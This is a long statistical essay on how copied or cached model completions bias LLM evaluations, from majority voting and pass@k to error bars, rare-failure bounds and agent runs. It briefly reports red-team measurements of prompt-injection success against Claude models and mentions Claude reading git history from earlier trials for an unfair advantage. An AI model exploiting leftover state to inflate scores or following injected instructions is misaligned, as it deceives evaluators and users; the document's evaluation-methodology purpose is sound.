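Evaluators also use repeated completions for voting. In this method, known as self-consistency, the system collects several answers to a question and returns the most common one. Unlike pass@k, voting doesn't need software to check whether an answer is correct.

With two possible answers and five independent votes, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

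If five votes are independent and each is right with probability p = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.837. If all five are copies of one draw, the majority is right exactly when that draw is right, so the probability is 0.70.

The gain from voting follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions, which include two options, equally competent voters who are right more often than wrong, and independent votes. Copied completions violate independence. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) calculates that for three votes, each right with probability p, the accuracy of the majority falls from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation between the votes rises from zero to one. In that paper's data on trading signals from language models, the votes had a correlation of 0.96 and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for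 independent votes. The 64.9% figure implies that p was about 0.60, so the majority was about as accurate as a single vote.

Equal copying affects majority votes less than it affects pass@k. If each of five draws appears four times, the vote over all 20 records has the same winner as the vote over the five draws. Unequal copying can be much worse. If one draw fills three of the five places and the other two are fresh, the copied draw always wins. Accuracy at p = 0.7 is then 0.70, while a vote over three independent draws would reach 0.784.

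Copies overstate the accuracy of majority voting on questions where the vote tends to go wrong. With two possible answers, this happens when p is below one half. For p = 0.3, a majority vote over five independent samples is right 16% of the time, but a vote over five copies is right 30% of the time. Across a benchmark, the errors can partly cancel. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.3, average voting accuracy is 57.7% with five independent samples and 60% with five copies.

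With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over many answers. Bay and Yearick show that, as the number of votes grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Copies therefore overstate the accuracy of a large vote on questions where the most common answer is wrong but the model is sometimes right. On the 500 mathematics problems in their session data, the small Llama model was right about 27% of the time on a single attempt. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, and at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88%. If a cache had copied one completion per problem, the expected value of all three figures would have been 27%.

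### Curves of success against number of attempts

Researchers fit curves to pass@k in order to predict what a model could do with many more attempts than they can afford to sample. One common curve is a power law,

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b),

where pass@k is the benchmark average, a and b are constants, and a larger b means that additional attempts close the remaining gap faster.

If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The benchmark average improves much more slowly, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced to questions with very small p that take many attempts to solve. The number of such questions and how close their p is to zero determine b.

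Copies distort this part of the curve most, because a question with very small p usually needs more than m fresh draws to produce a success. If every trial copies the same draw, the curve is flat and the fitted b is zero, so more attempts appear not to help. If the trials copy several different draws, the curve rises at first and then levels off.

Suppose a benchmark's tasks have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k fresh attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), or 0.048 at k = 20. If five draws are recorded four times each, the expected measured failure rate at k = 20 is 1/6, or 0.167. If one draw is recorded 20 times, the expected rate is 1/2 at every k. An analyst who didn't know about the cache could mistake this flat pass@k curve for the limit of the model's ability.

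A smooth curve across values of k doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that estimates for different k come from the same data and aren't independent. For a single question, the count c determines all of them. In the example with five draws and 20 records, a question can produce only six different curves, one for each value of j.

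Kazdan and colleagues propose fitting the distribution of p across questions directly. They use a beta distribution, a two-parameter family on the range from 0 to 1, and choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each question. They assume that every attempt is a fresh draw. If all trials are copies, every question has 0 or n successes, and the best fit moves toward a distribution in which each question has p = 0 or p = 1. The forecast is then the same for any number of attempts.

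Their method for saving samples would fail in a different way. It sends the next attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. If a cache copies the first completion, a question whose first attempt fails never gets a success. After one pass through the benchmark, the method would use the rest of its budget replaying failures. The proof that its estimates converge requires every question to eventually produce more successes, which copied failures prevent.

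Even a distribution that fits the counts perfectly can't replace the missing draws. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n independent attempts per question determine the benchmark's pass@k only up to k = n, even with an unlimited number of questions. For larger k, different distributions of p can produce the same counts but different values of pass@k, so a forecast generally depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If only m of the n records are independent attempts and the rest are copies, the limit is k = m.

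Singh and Singh measured the resulting uncertainty on released data with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated which failure rates at k = 1,000 would be consistent with the counts from a much smaller evaluation. With 16 attempts per problem on a mathematics benchmark, the highest such rate was 183 times the lowest for Llama-3-8B and 2,612 times the lowest for Llama-3-70B. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to about 3% for both models. Recording 16 fresh draws four times each produces 64 records per problem, but the uncertainty is still that of 16 attempts.

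## What copied completions do to averages and error bars

Average accuracy is the same as pass@1, so copied completions don't bias it, but they make it less precise than the same number of independent trials would. Ten copies of one completion give no more information about p than the completion itself, so a formula that counts them as ten observations gives an error bar that is too small.

Evaluators usually express a score's precision as a standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would have if the whole evaluation were repeated many times. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

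### Two sources of variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score then varies for two reasons. Another sample of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. With N questions and K independent answers to each, the variance of the average score is

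[Var(question means) + E(within-question variance) / K] / N.

For pass-or-fail questions, the question mean is p and the within-question variance is p(1 − p). Repeats reduce only the second term.

If a cache copies one completion into all n trials of a question, K is 1 regardless of n. If it records each of m fresh draws equally often, K is m.

Miller gives the example of a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of the question means is 1/12 and the average within-question variance is 1/6. Two independent answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, while copied answers leave it unchanged. No number of independent answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

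Evaluators also use this formula to plan experiments. For two models on 198 such questions, Miller calculates that the smallest true difference a test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. (The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the true differences between the models, but its assumed correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, which lowers the two figures to about 12.9 and 6.8.) If the ten answers are copies, the experiment has only the power of a single run, and a correct analysis would detect a 7.5-point difference about one time in three, not four times in five.

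### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. Suppose each of n trials has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

(σ² / n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

An average of n_eff independent trials would have variance σ² / n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

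n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect. For trials of one question, ρ is the share of trial pairs whose completions come from the same draw. The table applies the formula to 20 recorded trials.

| What the 20 trials hold | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fresh draws | 0 | 20 |
| 5 draws, 4 records each | 0.158 | 5 |
| Random picks from a stored pool of 5 draws | 0.2 | 4.2 |
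| 1 draw recorded 16 times, 4 draws recorded once | 0.632 | 1.5 |
| 1 draw recorded 20 times | 1 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows each contain five different draws, but in the fourth row one draw dominates the average. Counting distinct draws therefore overstates the information when the cache copies some draws more often than others.

When an evaluator pools trials from a whole benchmark, trials of the same question are correlated even if each is a fresh draw, because they share the question's difficulty. For fresh draws, this intraclass correlation (ICC) equals the variance of the question means divided by the sum of that variance and the average within-question variance. It rises to 1 when every trial of a question reuses the same completion.

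Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with ten trials each, and the model has a 0.5 probability of answering any question correctly. Because the questions are equally difficult, 1,000 fresh trials are independent, and the standard error is √(0.25/1000), or 0.016. If each question instead has one sampled completion and nine copies of it, the effective sample size is 100 and the true standard error is √(0.25/100), or 0.05, but an evaluator who counts 1,000 trials still reports 0.016.

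Suppose a second model of the same kind scores six points higher. If we count all the trials, the standard error of the difference is 0.022, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, well above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The correct standard error is 0.071, which makes the gap about 0.85 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. With the smaller standard error, more than half of comparisons between equally good models would appear statistically significant.

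Biologists call this fault pseudoreplication. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, define it as having more data points than genuine replicates and analyzing them all as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of a researcher who measures two rats ten times each and tests whether they come from a population with a mean of 50. The p-value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ when the 20 measurements are treated as independent, and 0.287 when the sample size is correctly taken as two.

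### Standard errors clustered by question

Evaluators can account for copied completions in the error bar on average accuracy without knowing whether a cache copied any. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for groups of related questions, allow for any correlation within a group. Miller describes the method as a "sliding scale" between groups whose members are independent and groups that amount to a single observation. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

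Repeated trials of one question also form a group. If every question has the same number of trials, the standard error is the standard deviation of the N question averages divided by √N. In the example with 100 questions, ten fresh draws per question give averages with a standard deviation of 0.158, so the standard error is 0.016. With copies, every average is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard error is 0.05. Both standard errors are correct, because the method is valid however the trials within a question depend on one another, provided there are a reasonably large number of independent questions.

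Clustering can't repair pass@k, because copies shift the estimate itself. Adding questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

In February 2026, NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguished generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions, from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark. The clustered standard error is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, where the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The correct variance for benchmark accuracy is the average within-question variance divided by NK, and evaluators have to estimate the within-question variance from differences between repeats. Copied repeats don't differ, so the estimated standard error is zero.

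Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculated both kinds of interval for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and a temperature of 0.3 for most models. GPT-4.1's 95% interval was 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the fixed set. If the five runs had been copies of a single run, the fixed-set formula would have given a width of zero, but the correct width would have been about 9.2 points.

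Copying would have only slightly reduced the precision of estimates of these models' performance on new problems. On average, 80% of the problems had five passes or five failures, so most of the variance came from the choice of problems. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repeats could narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Replacing its five fresh runs with copies would have increased the true standard error by about 12%. The loss of precision would be greater on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty, or at higher temperatures.

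Pooling the trials caused a much larger error than that, even with fresh draws. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and in simulations it contained the true value only 60% to 72% of the time instead of 95%. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

### Run-to-run variation that falls to zero

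Many evaluators measure noise by running the whole benchmark several times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that some published evaluations report no other measure of noise. If every run after the first reuses cached completions, all the scores are identical and the standard deviation is zero, which a reader would take to mean that the model is very stable.

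Real variation between runs is often large enough to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by software agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. Single-run scores could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. On the much smaller Codex problem set, Song and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.9 points across 128 sampled runs of seven older models. GPT-4-Turbo's best run was 11 points above its worst.

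Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Copying leaves the estimate of their total roughly correct but assigns all of it to data noise. In the example where every question has p = 0.5, the true variance of a single answer is 0.25, all of it prediction noise. With copies, the estimated prediction noise is zero and the estimated data noise is 0.25, so the analyst would conclude that further repeats would waste money.

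This mistake matters when the evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, which cancels much of the data noise in the difference between their scores. Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than the data noise that remains. For a typical pair of models on the 164 Codex problems, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference at about 8 points with one answer per question. Wang's figure falls to 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers per question, but averaging copies of one answer would leave it at about 8.

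*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the ICC beside accuracy as a measure of stability, and calls 0.75 or more good reliability. It also advises against trusting a gain in accuracy unless the ICC rises too. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, it reports an ICC of 0.304 for GPT-4o with search and 0.629 for GPT-5 with search. Either model would have had an ICC of 1 if a cache had copied its first answer to each question, unless those answers were all right or all wrong.

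An evaluator who sees an ICC of 1 may also stop repeating trials. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC to calculate how many runs each agent configuration needs for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. The standard formula gives four runs when the ICC is 0.5. If the pilot runs were copies, the formula would indicate that one run is enough.

### What guidance on repeats assumes

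Recent guidance generally recommends running each question several times, on the assumption that every run produces a new completion. NIST advises that more trials per item can make estimates of generalized accuracy more precise, but copied completions can't add that precision. Mustahsan and colleagues give a standard error that divides by the total number of trials, although they warn elsewhere against pooling trials. On one of their benchmarks, they ran 50 questions 64 times each and found intraclass correlations (ICCs) between about 0.50 and 0.71. If the pooled formula were used there to estimate performance on new questions, the standard error would be about six times too small with fresh completions and eight times too small if all 64 trials of each question were copies of one completion.

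Zhou and colleagues list provider caching among the possible violations of their assumptions. They checked whether pass rates differed between the first, second and later runs, and whether neighboring runs agreed unusually often. They acknowledge that neither check could detect a provider returning the same cached response every time. Such caching would leave almost no variation between runs of the same problem and produce an ICC near 1. Only Qwen-Turbo's ICC was close to that, at 0.95.

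*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) recommends at least five re-runs when a language model judges other models' answers. The share of verdicts that flipped over ten re-runs at temperature zero ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark. A cache can't have answered every re-run, since some verdicts changed. If a cache had answered some of them, the true flip rates would be higher than the reported ones.

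Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, published a comparison of methods in July 2026. They assume that runs of the same input are independent, with "no sequential dependencies between runs due to stateful APIs or caching." All their methods use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores forms the confidence interval.

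They simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% and built intervals for 2,000 simulated datasets in each setting. Coverage is the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy, and should be 95%. These are the results for 200 inputs, with five runs per input for every method except the first:

| Method | What each resample uses | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bootstrap | Inputs with a single run each | 96.0% | 0.127 |
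| Single-draw cluster | Inputs, then one run of each | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Cluster | Inputs with all their runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Hierarchical | Inputs, then a resample of their runs | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Mode-aggregate | Inputs with their most common answer | 0.0% | 0.089 |

Indeed recommends the cluster bootstrap, which produced the narrowest intervals, with coverage close to the intended level. The single-draw method gives the uncertainty of one run, although the reported score is the average of five runs. The hierarchical method counts much of the variation between runs twice. The mode-aggregate method fails because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote, which differs from the accuracy of a single answer.

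With full copying, every run of an input is identical, so all five methods would give essentially the same interval, about 0.127 wide. The cluster bootstrap would still have the right coverage even though the data violate Indeed's independence assumption, for the same reason that clustered standard errors remain valid. The evaluator would save the money and time needed for extra runs but lose the narrower interval that five real runs provide.

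Indeed's formula shows how much is at stake in a particular evaluation. Compared with a single run, n runs multiply the width of the interval by

√{[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n},

where ρ is the ICC. The engineers tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by comparing each model's accuracy with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used five runs at temperature zero. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, the difference between the two prompts had an ICC of 0.89, so five runs would narrow the interval by only about 5%, and copying would do little harm. For Qwen 3 8B it was 0.02, and five runs cut the width by more than half. Step-by-step instructions lowered that model's accuracy by 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Five copies would have given an interval about 2.2 times as wide, and around the same estimate it would have included zero.

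## What copied completions do to estimates of rare failures and risk

Copied completions usually cause an evaluation to miss a rare failure, because repeating a harmless completion gives no new chance to observe one. If the cached completion happens to be a failure, the copies make that failure look certain.

Let p now be the chance that one fresh draw shows the behavior an evaluator is looking for, such as giving harmful instructions. The chance that m fresh draws show it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.01, that chance is 0.951 for 300 fresh draws, but only 0.01 for 300 copies of one draw.

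If a behavior has probability p on each draw, it takes about 3/p fresh draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 draws when p is 0.01 and three million when p is one in a million. Even a rate that low matters in a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, would produce one such output a day on average.

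### Upper bounds after no failures

An evaluator who sees no failures in n independent trials can still put an upper limit on p. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any larger p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the term 0.05^(1/n) is about exp(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. The bound is therefore about 3/n.

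If some trials are copies, the correct bound uses m, the number of fresh draws, instead of n, the total number of trials. With 1,000 trials from 10 fresh draws and no failures, an evaluator using n would claim that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time, but the data only support an upper limit of 25.9%.

| Fresh draws behind 1,000 clean trials | Chance of seeing a failure if p = 0.01 | Correct 95% upper bound |
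|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 95.0% |
| 10 | 0.096 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 0.634 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.951 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | more than 0.999 | 0.3% |

A model that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of producing no failures in ten fresh draws. When that happens, the evaluator would report an upper limit on the failure rate that is less than one-thirtieth of the true rate.

Uneven copying reduces the effective sample size for an average, but it doesn't weaken this bound. If all the records pass, then every draw passed, however often the cache repeated each one. For example, if one draw fills 16 records and four others fill one each, and all 20 records pass, the bound is still 45.1%, the value for five draws.

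### False alarms

If a model fails on a prompt with probability 0.01 and the evaluator copies one draw 300 times, about one run in a hundred will record 300 failures out of 300. An evaluator who treats those copies as independent trials would then calculate a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/300), or about 99%, on the model's failure rate for that prompt.

On a test set of 1,000 prompts that each have a failure probability of p = 0.01, about ten would appear to fail every time and the rest never. In a rerun with an empty cache, a different ten would appear to fail. If a developer treated the first ten as the model's weak points and retrained it to fix them, the failure rate on those prompts would seem to fall from 100% to almost zero, even if the retraining changed nothing. The retrained model would have a new name and therefore a new cache key, so each prompt would get a new first draw,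 which would pass with probability 0.99.

### Average rates and worst prompts

Copying completions doesn't bias the average failure rate over many different prompts, but it widens the margin of error, as it does for average accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports one such average. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 each of 61 malicious requests ten times in a coding tool, and the model refused 90.3% of the time.

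The bound after no failures also applies to the average failure rate across prompts, even if some prompts are riskier than others. For a given average rate, a clean record is most likely when all prompts are equally risky, so the formula is conservative. One clean draw on each of 1,000 different prompts therefore limits their average failure rate to 0.3%, but any single prompt could still fail as much as 95% of the time.

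Angell and colleagues measured how much an evaluation can miss when it uses a single output per prompt. They sent five open models 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks, and drew 10,000 outputs per query at temperature 1. A separate model scored each output for harm. For comparison, they also generated one output per query by always choosing the most likely token.

| Model | Queries with a harmful output, one output each | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
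|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If all 10,000 outputs for each query had been copies of one draw, the last column's expected value would have been the average harm rate of a single sampled output, which is probably much closer to the middle column. Copies could also have changed the ranking, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Qwen model switched places after 1,000 samples per query.

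But the last column is sensitive to scoring errors. If the scoring model wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, a query with no harmful outputs would have a 63% chance of counting as harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such models make mistakes.

With full copying, the measured failure rate of the worst query can only be 0% or 100%. If all 313 queries had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be a 96% chance that at least one appeared to fail every time. With 100 fresh draws per query, the highest measured rate would usually be 4% or 5%. That is still too high, because the maximum selects the query that happened to fail most often, but it is much closer to the true 1%.

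Estimating the worst rate also requires enough different prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the queries without trying to make them more effective, and the chance of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

These small rates came from importance sampling, which draws outputs from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To correct for the change, it weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. On the benchmarks tested, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

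Importance sampling still needs fresh draws. Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives one 20% of the time, with each counting as 0.0005. In 500 fresh draws, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is close to 0.0001. With 500 copies of one draw, the estimate has an 80% chance of being zero and a 20% chance of being 0.0005, which is five times too high.

### Success within several attempts

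Tests for dangerous capabilities often use pass@k, the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, because an attacker can keep trying and use whatever works. Copied completions bias pass@k downward. A low figure is reassuring when it measures attacks on the model or harmful tasks the model can carry out, so this bias can make the model look safer than it is.

Anthropic's system card reports how often prompt injection attacks succeed on average and how often at least one attempt succeeds. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before answering, without Anthropic's additional detectors. The last column is a hypothetical calculation of how copying would change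 the results, and it does not imply that Anthropic's or Gray Swan's results came from a cache.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected scenarios if all 200 results were copies of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 3.7 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 1.1 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.1 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 resisted 99.7% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once in more than a sixth of the scenarios. Copied completions would not change the expected percentage of successful attempts, so an evaluator who checked only that percentage would not notice them.

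The Fable 5.1 row mostly describes the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's safeguards sent 95% of the requests to that model. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded on any of them. For 369 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate is 0.8%. If the 369 answers had been copies of only 40 fresh draws, the bound would be 7.2%. Neither bound would apply to attacks in general, because the safeguards determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered.

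In another of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with five trials for each of 50 categories of crash. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of the 250 trials, or 52.4%. If the five trials in each category were copies of a single trial, the expected number of categories with a working attack would be about 26. With five independent trials, the expected number could be as high as about 49, if every category were equally hard.

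Copying can also hide the difference between a model that solves nearly every task within a few attempts and one that doesn't. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If the later attempts had been copies of the first, the share of tasks Astra left unsolved would have stayed at 12% instead of falling to 0.8%.

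Copied completions bias reliability estimates in the opposite direction, because reliability requires every attempt to go well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker has n attempts to get harmful help over several turns of conversation. The model passes only if it stays safe in all n, which is pass^k with a safe response counted as a success. A model that is safe 99% of the time has a 37% chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts. If the test replayed one conversation 100 times, the model would appear to withstand all 100 attempts 99% of the time.

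An evaluator needs about 3,000 fresh draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The result applies only to the situations tested. Astra never attacked the decoy targets that OpenAI planted in a set of very hard hacking tasks, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't show the model would respect limits elsewhere.

### Forecasts of rare behavior

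Evaluators can test only a small fraction of the queries that a widely used model will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict the riskiest query in a large set from a much smaller sample. They call p, the chance that one output to a query shows the behavior, the query's elicitation probability. They convert it into a score,

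ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. For the ten highest-scoring queries in the sample, they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high:

ln(share) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a line like this in the upper tail of many distributions. The forecast for the riskiest of n queries comes from setting the share to 1/n, reading the score ψ off the line, and converting it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

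For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.011 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.066. Their scores are −1.5 and −1.0, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5. The forecast is then p = 0.19 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 0.37 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

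In these main tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular answer directly from the model's token scores, without repeated draws. A cache can store those scores without distorting the result.

They used repeated draws in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many different answers could contain the dangerous information. For each of 10,000 queries, they drew 100 outputs and counted how many included a telltale keyword. If fewer than ten queries on a topic had any such output, they drew 500 per query. Forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Simply using the highest rate in the sample was off by a factor of about three. (The average absolute error in p is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix.)

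If the 100 outputs for each query were copies of one output, every estimate of p would be 0 or 1. The corresponding scores would be minus or plus infinity, and no line can fit them, so the evaluator would at least notice that something was wrong. The rule for drawing 500 outputs wouldn't help if the extra 400 were copies too.

Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose a sample has 1,000 queries with p = 0.01, and each query's 100 recorded outputs are 10 fresh draws recorded 10 times each. About 96 queries would have a measured rate of 10% or more, and the ten highest would all be at 10% or 20%. The forecast would start from rates 10 or 20 times the true rate. With 100 fresh draws per query, most of the ten highest would be at 4% or 5%.

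Copying could also corrupt the set of queries. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries per topic by sending it the same instructions repeatedly at temperature 1. A cache keyed on the request would have returned one query 100,000 times. If it had returned each query ten times, the ten highest scores in a sample would all belong to the same query, and there would be no slope to fit. For a separate test of misaligned behavior, they generated about 100,000 system prompts, 35 from each of 2,835 combinations of topic, tone and other settings. The same kind of cache would have produced at most 2,835 different prompts.

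Angell and colleagues instead forecast risk by using the measured failure rates to estimate F(t), the share of queries with a rate of at most t. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is then 1 − F(t)^n. With full copying, every measured rate is 0 or 1, so F(t) is the same for every threshold between 0 and 1. If the average rate were 0.01, the method would typically forecast about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 new queries fails more than 90% of the time, even if no query actually fails more than 1% of the time.

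Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Forecasting this risk requires only one fresh output per query. If the queries are drawn independently from the same population, the risk is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the population's average failure rate. Copied outputs don't bias the estimate of p̄, but a small sample of queries may include none of the rare ones that account for most of p̄.

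## Partial reuse in agent runs, graders and similar prompts

Most of the trials discussed so far were single completions, either newly sampled or copied whole. In an agent's trial, the model reads a task, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result, and acts again, sometimes dozens of times. Each action takes a separate call to the model. If a cache answers the first few calls and the model answers the rest, the trials all differ, but they are correlated because they share a beginning.

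### Shared first steps in agent runs

Each call in an agent run normally includes the run's history, so the cache key covers that history too. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and a cache keyed on the request alone sits between it and the model. In the first trial, the agent lists the files, opens one and runs the tests. In the second trial, the first request contains only the task, so it hits the cache and the agent lists the files again. The listing and the file's contents are unchanged, so the next two requests also hit, and the agent opens the same file and runs the tests. This time the test report gives a running time of 2.38 seconds instead of 2.41, so the fourth request is new and the model samples each action from then on. The documentation for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many model providers, describes the same rule for its exact-match caches, where any change to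 the conversation causes a miss.

How much the trials share therefore depends on when a tool first returns something new. If no tool ever does, the whole trial is a copy. Some caches also deliberately remove small differences. NeMo Relay, NVIDIA's software for managing agents' model and tool calls, has a cache that normalizes the random IDs attached to tool calls so that they don't cause misses. NVIDIA notes that timestamps and other random IDs in a prompt still prevent hits. By default, the cache serves only requests at temperature zero, but users can extend it to sampled ones. An optional second cache stores tool results, which could lengthen the shared beginning by returning the old test report with the same running time.

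Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files or cached data can make trials fail together. Leftover state can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier trials. But a clean environment also makes tool results more repeatable, so a cache outside the environment will match more requests, and carefully isolated trials may end up sharing more steps than trials run with less care.

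### The correlation from a shared step

Let Y be 1 if a trial succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be the step that all the trials share. Once S is fixed, the rest of each trial is a fresh draw, so the outcomes are independent given S. The covariance of two outcomes is the average covariance given S, which is zero, plus the covariance of their expected values given S:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = 0 + Cov(E[Y₁|S], E[Y₂|S]) = Var(E[Y|S]).

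Dividing by the variance of one outcome gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(E[Y|S]) / Var(Y).

ρ is the share of the outcome's variance that the shared step explains. It is 0 if the step does not affect the chance of success and 1 if the step fully determines the outcome. Sharing more steps can raise ρ but never lower it.

Suppose an agent begins by choosing one of two plans with equal probability. The first plan succeeds 80% of the time and the second 10%. The overall success rate is 0.45, so Var(Y) = 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Each plan's rate is 0.35 from the average, so Var(E[Y|S]) = 0.35² = 0.1225, and ρ = 0.1225 / 0.2475 ≈ 0.495. The table compares trials that each choose their own plan to trials that all reuse one cached plan.

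| Expected result | Fresh plan in each trial | One shared plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| pass@5 | 0.950 | 0.705 |
| pass^5 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Effective sample size of ten trials | 10 | 1.8 |

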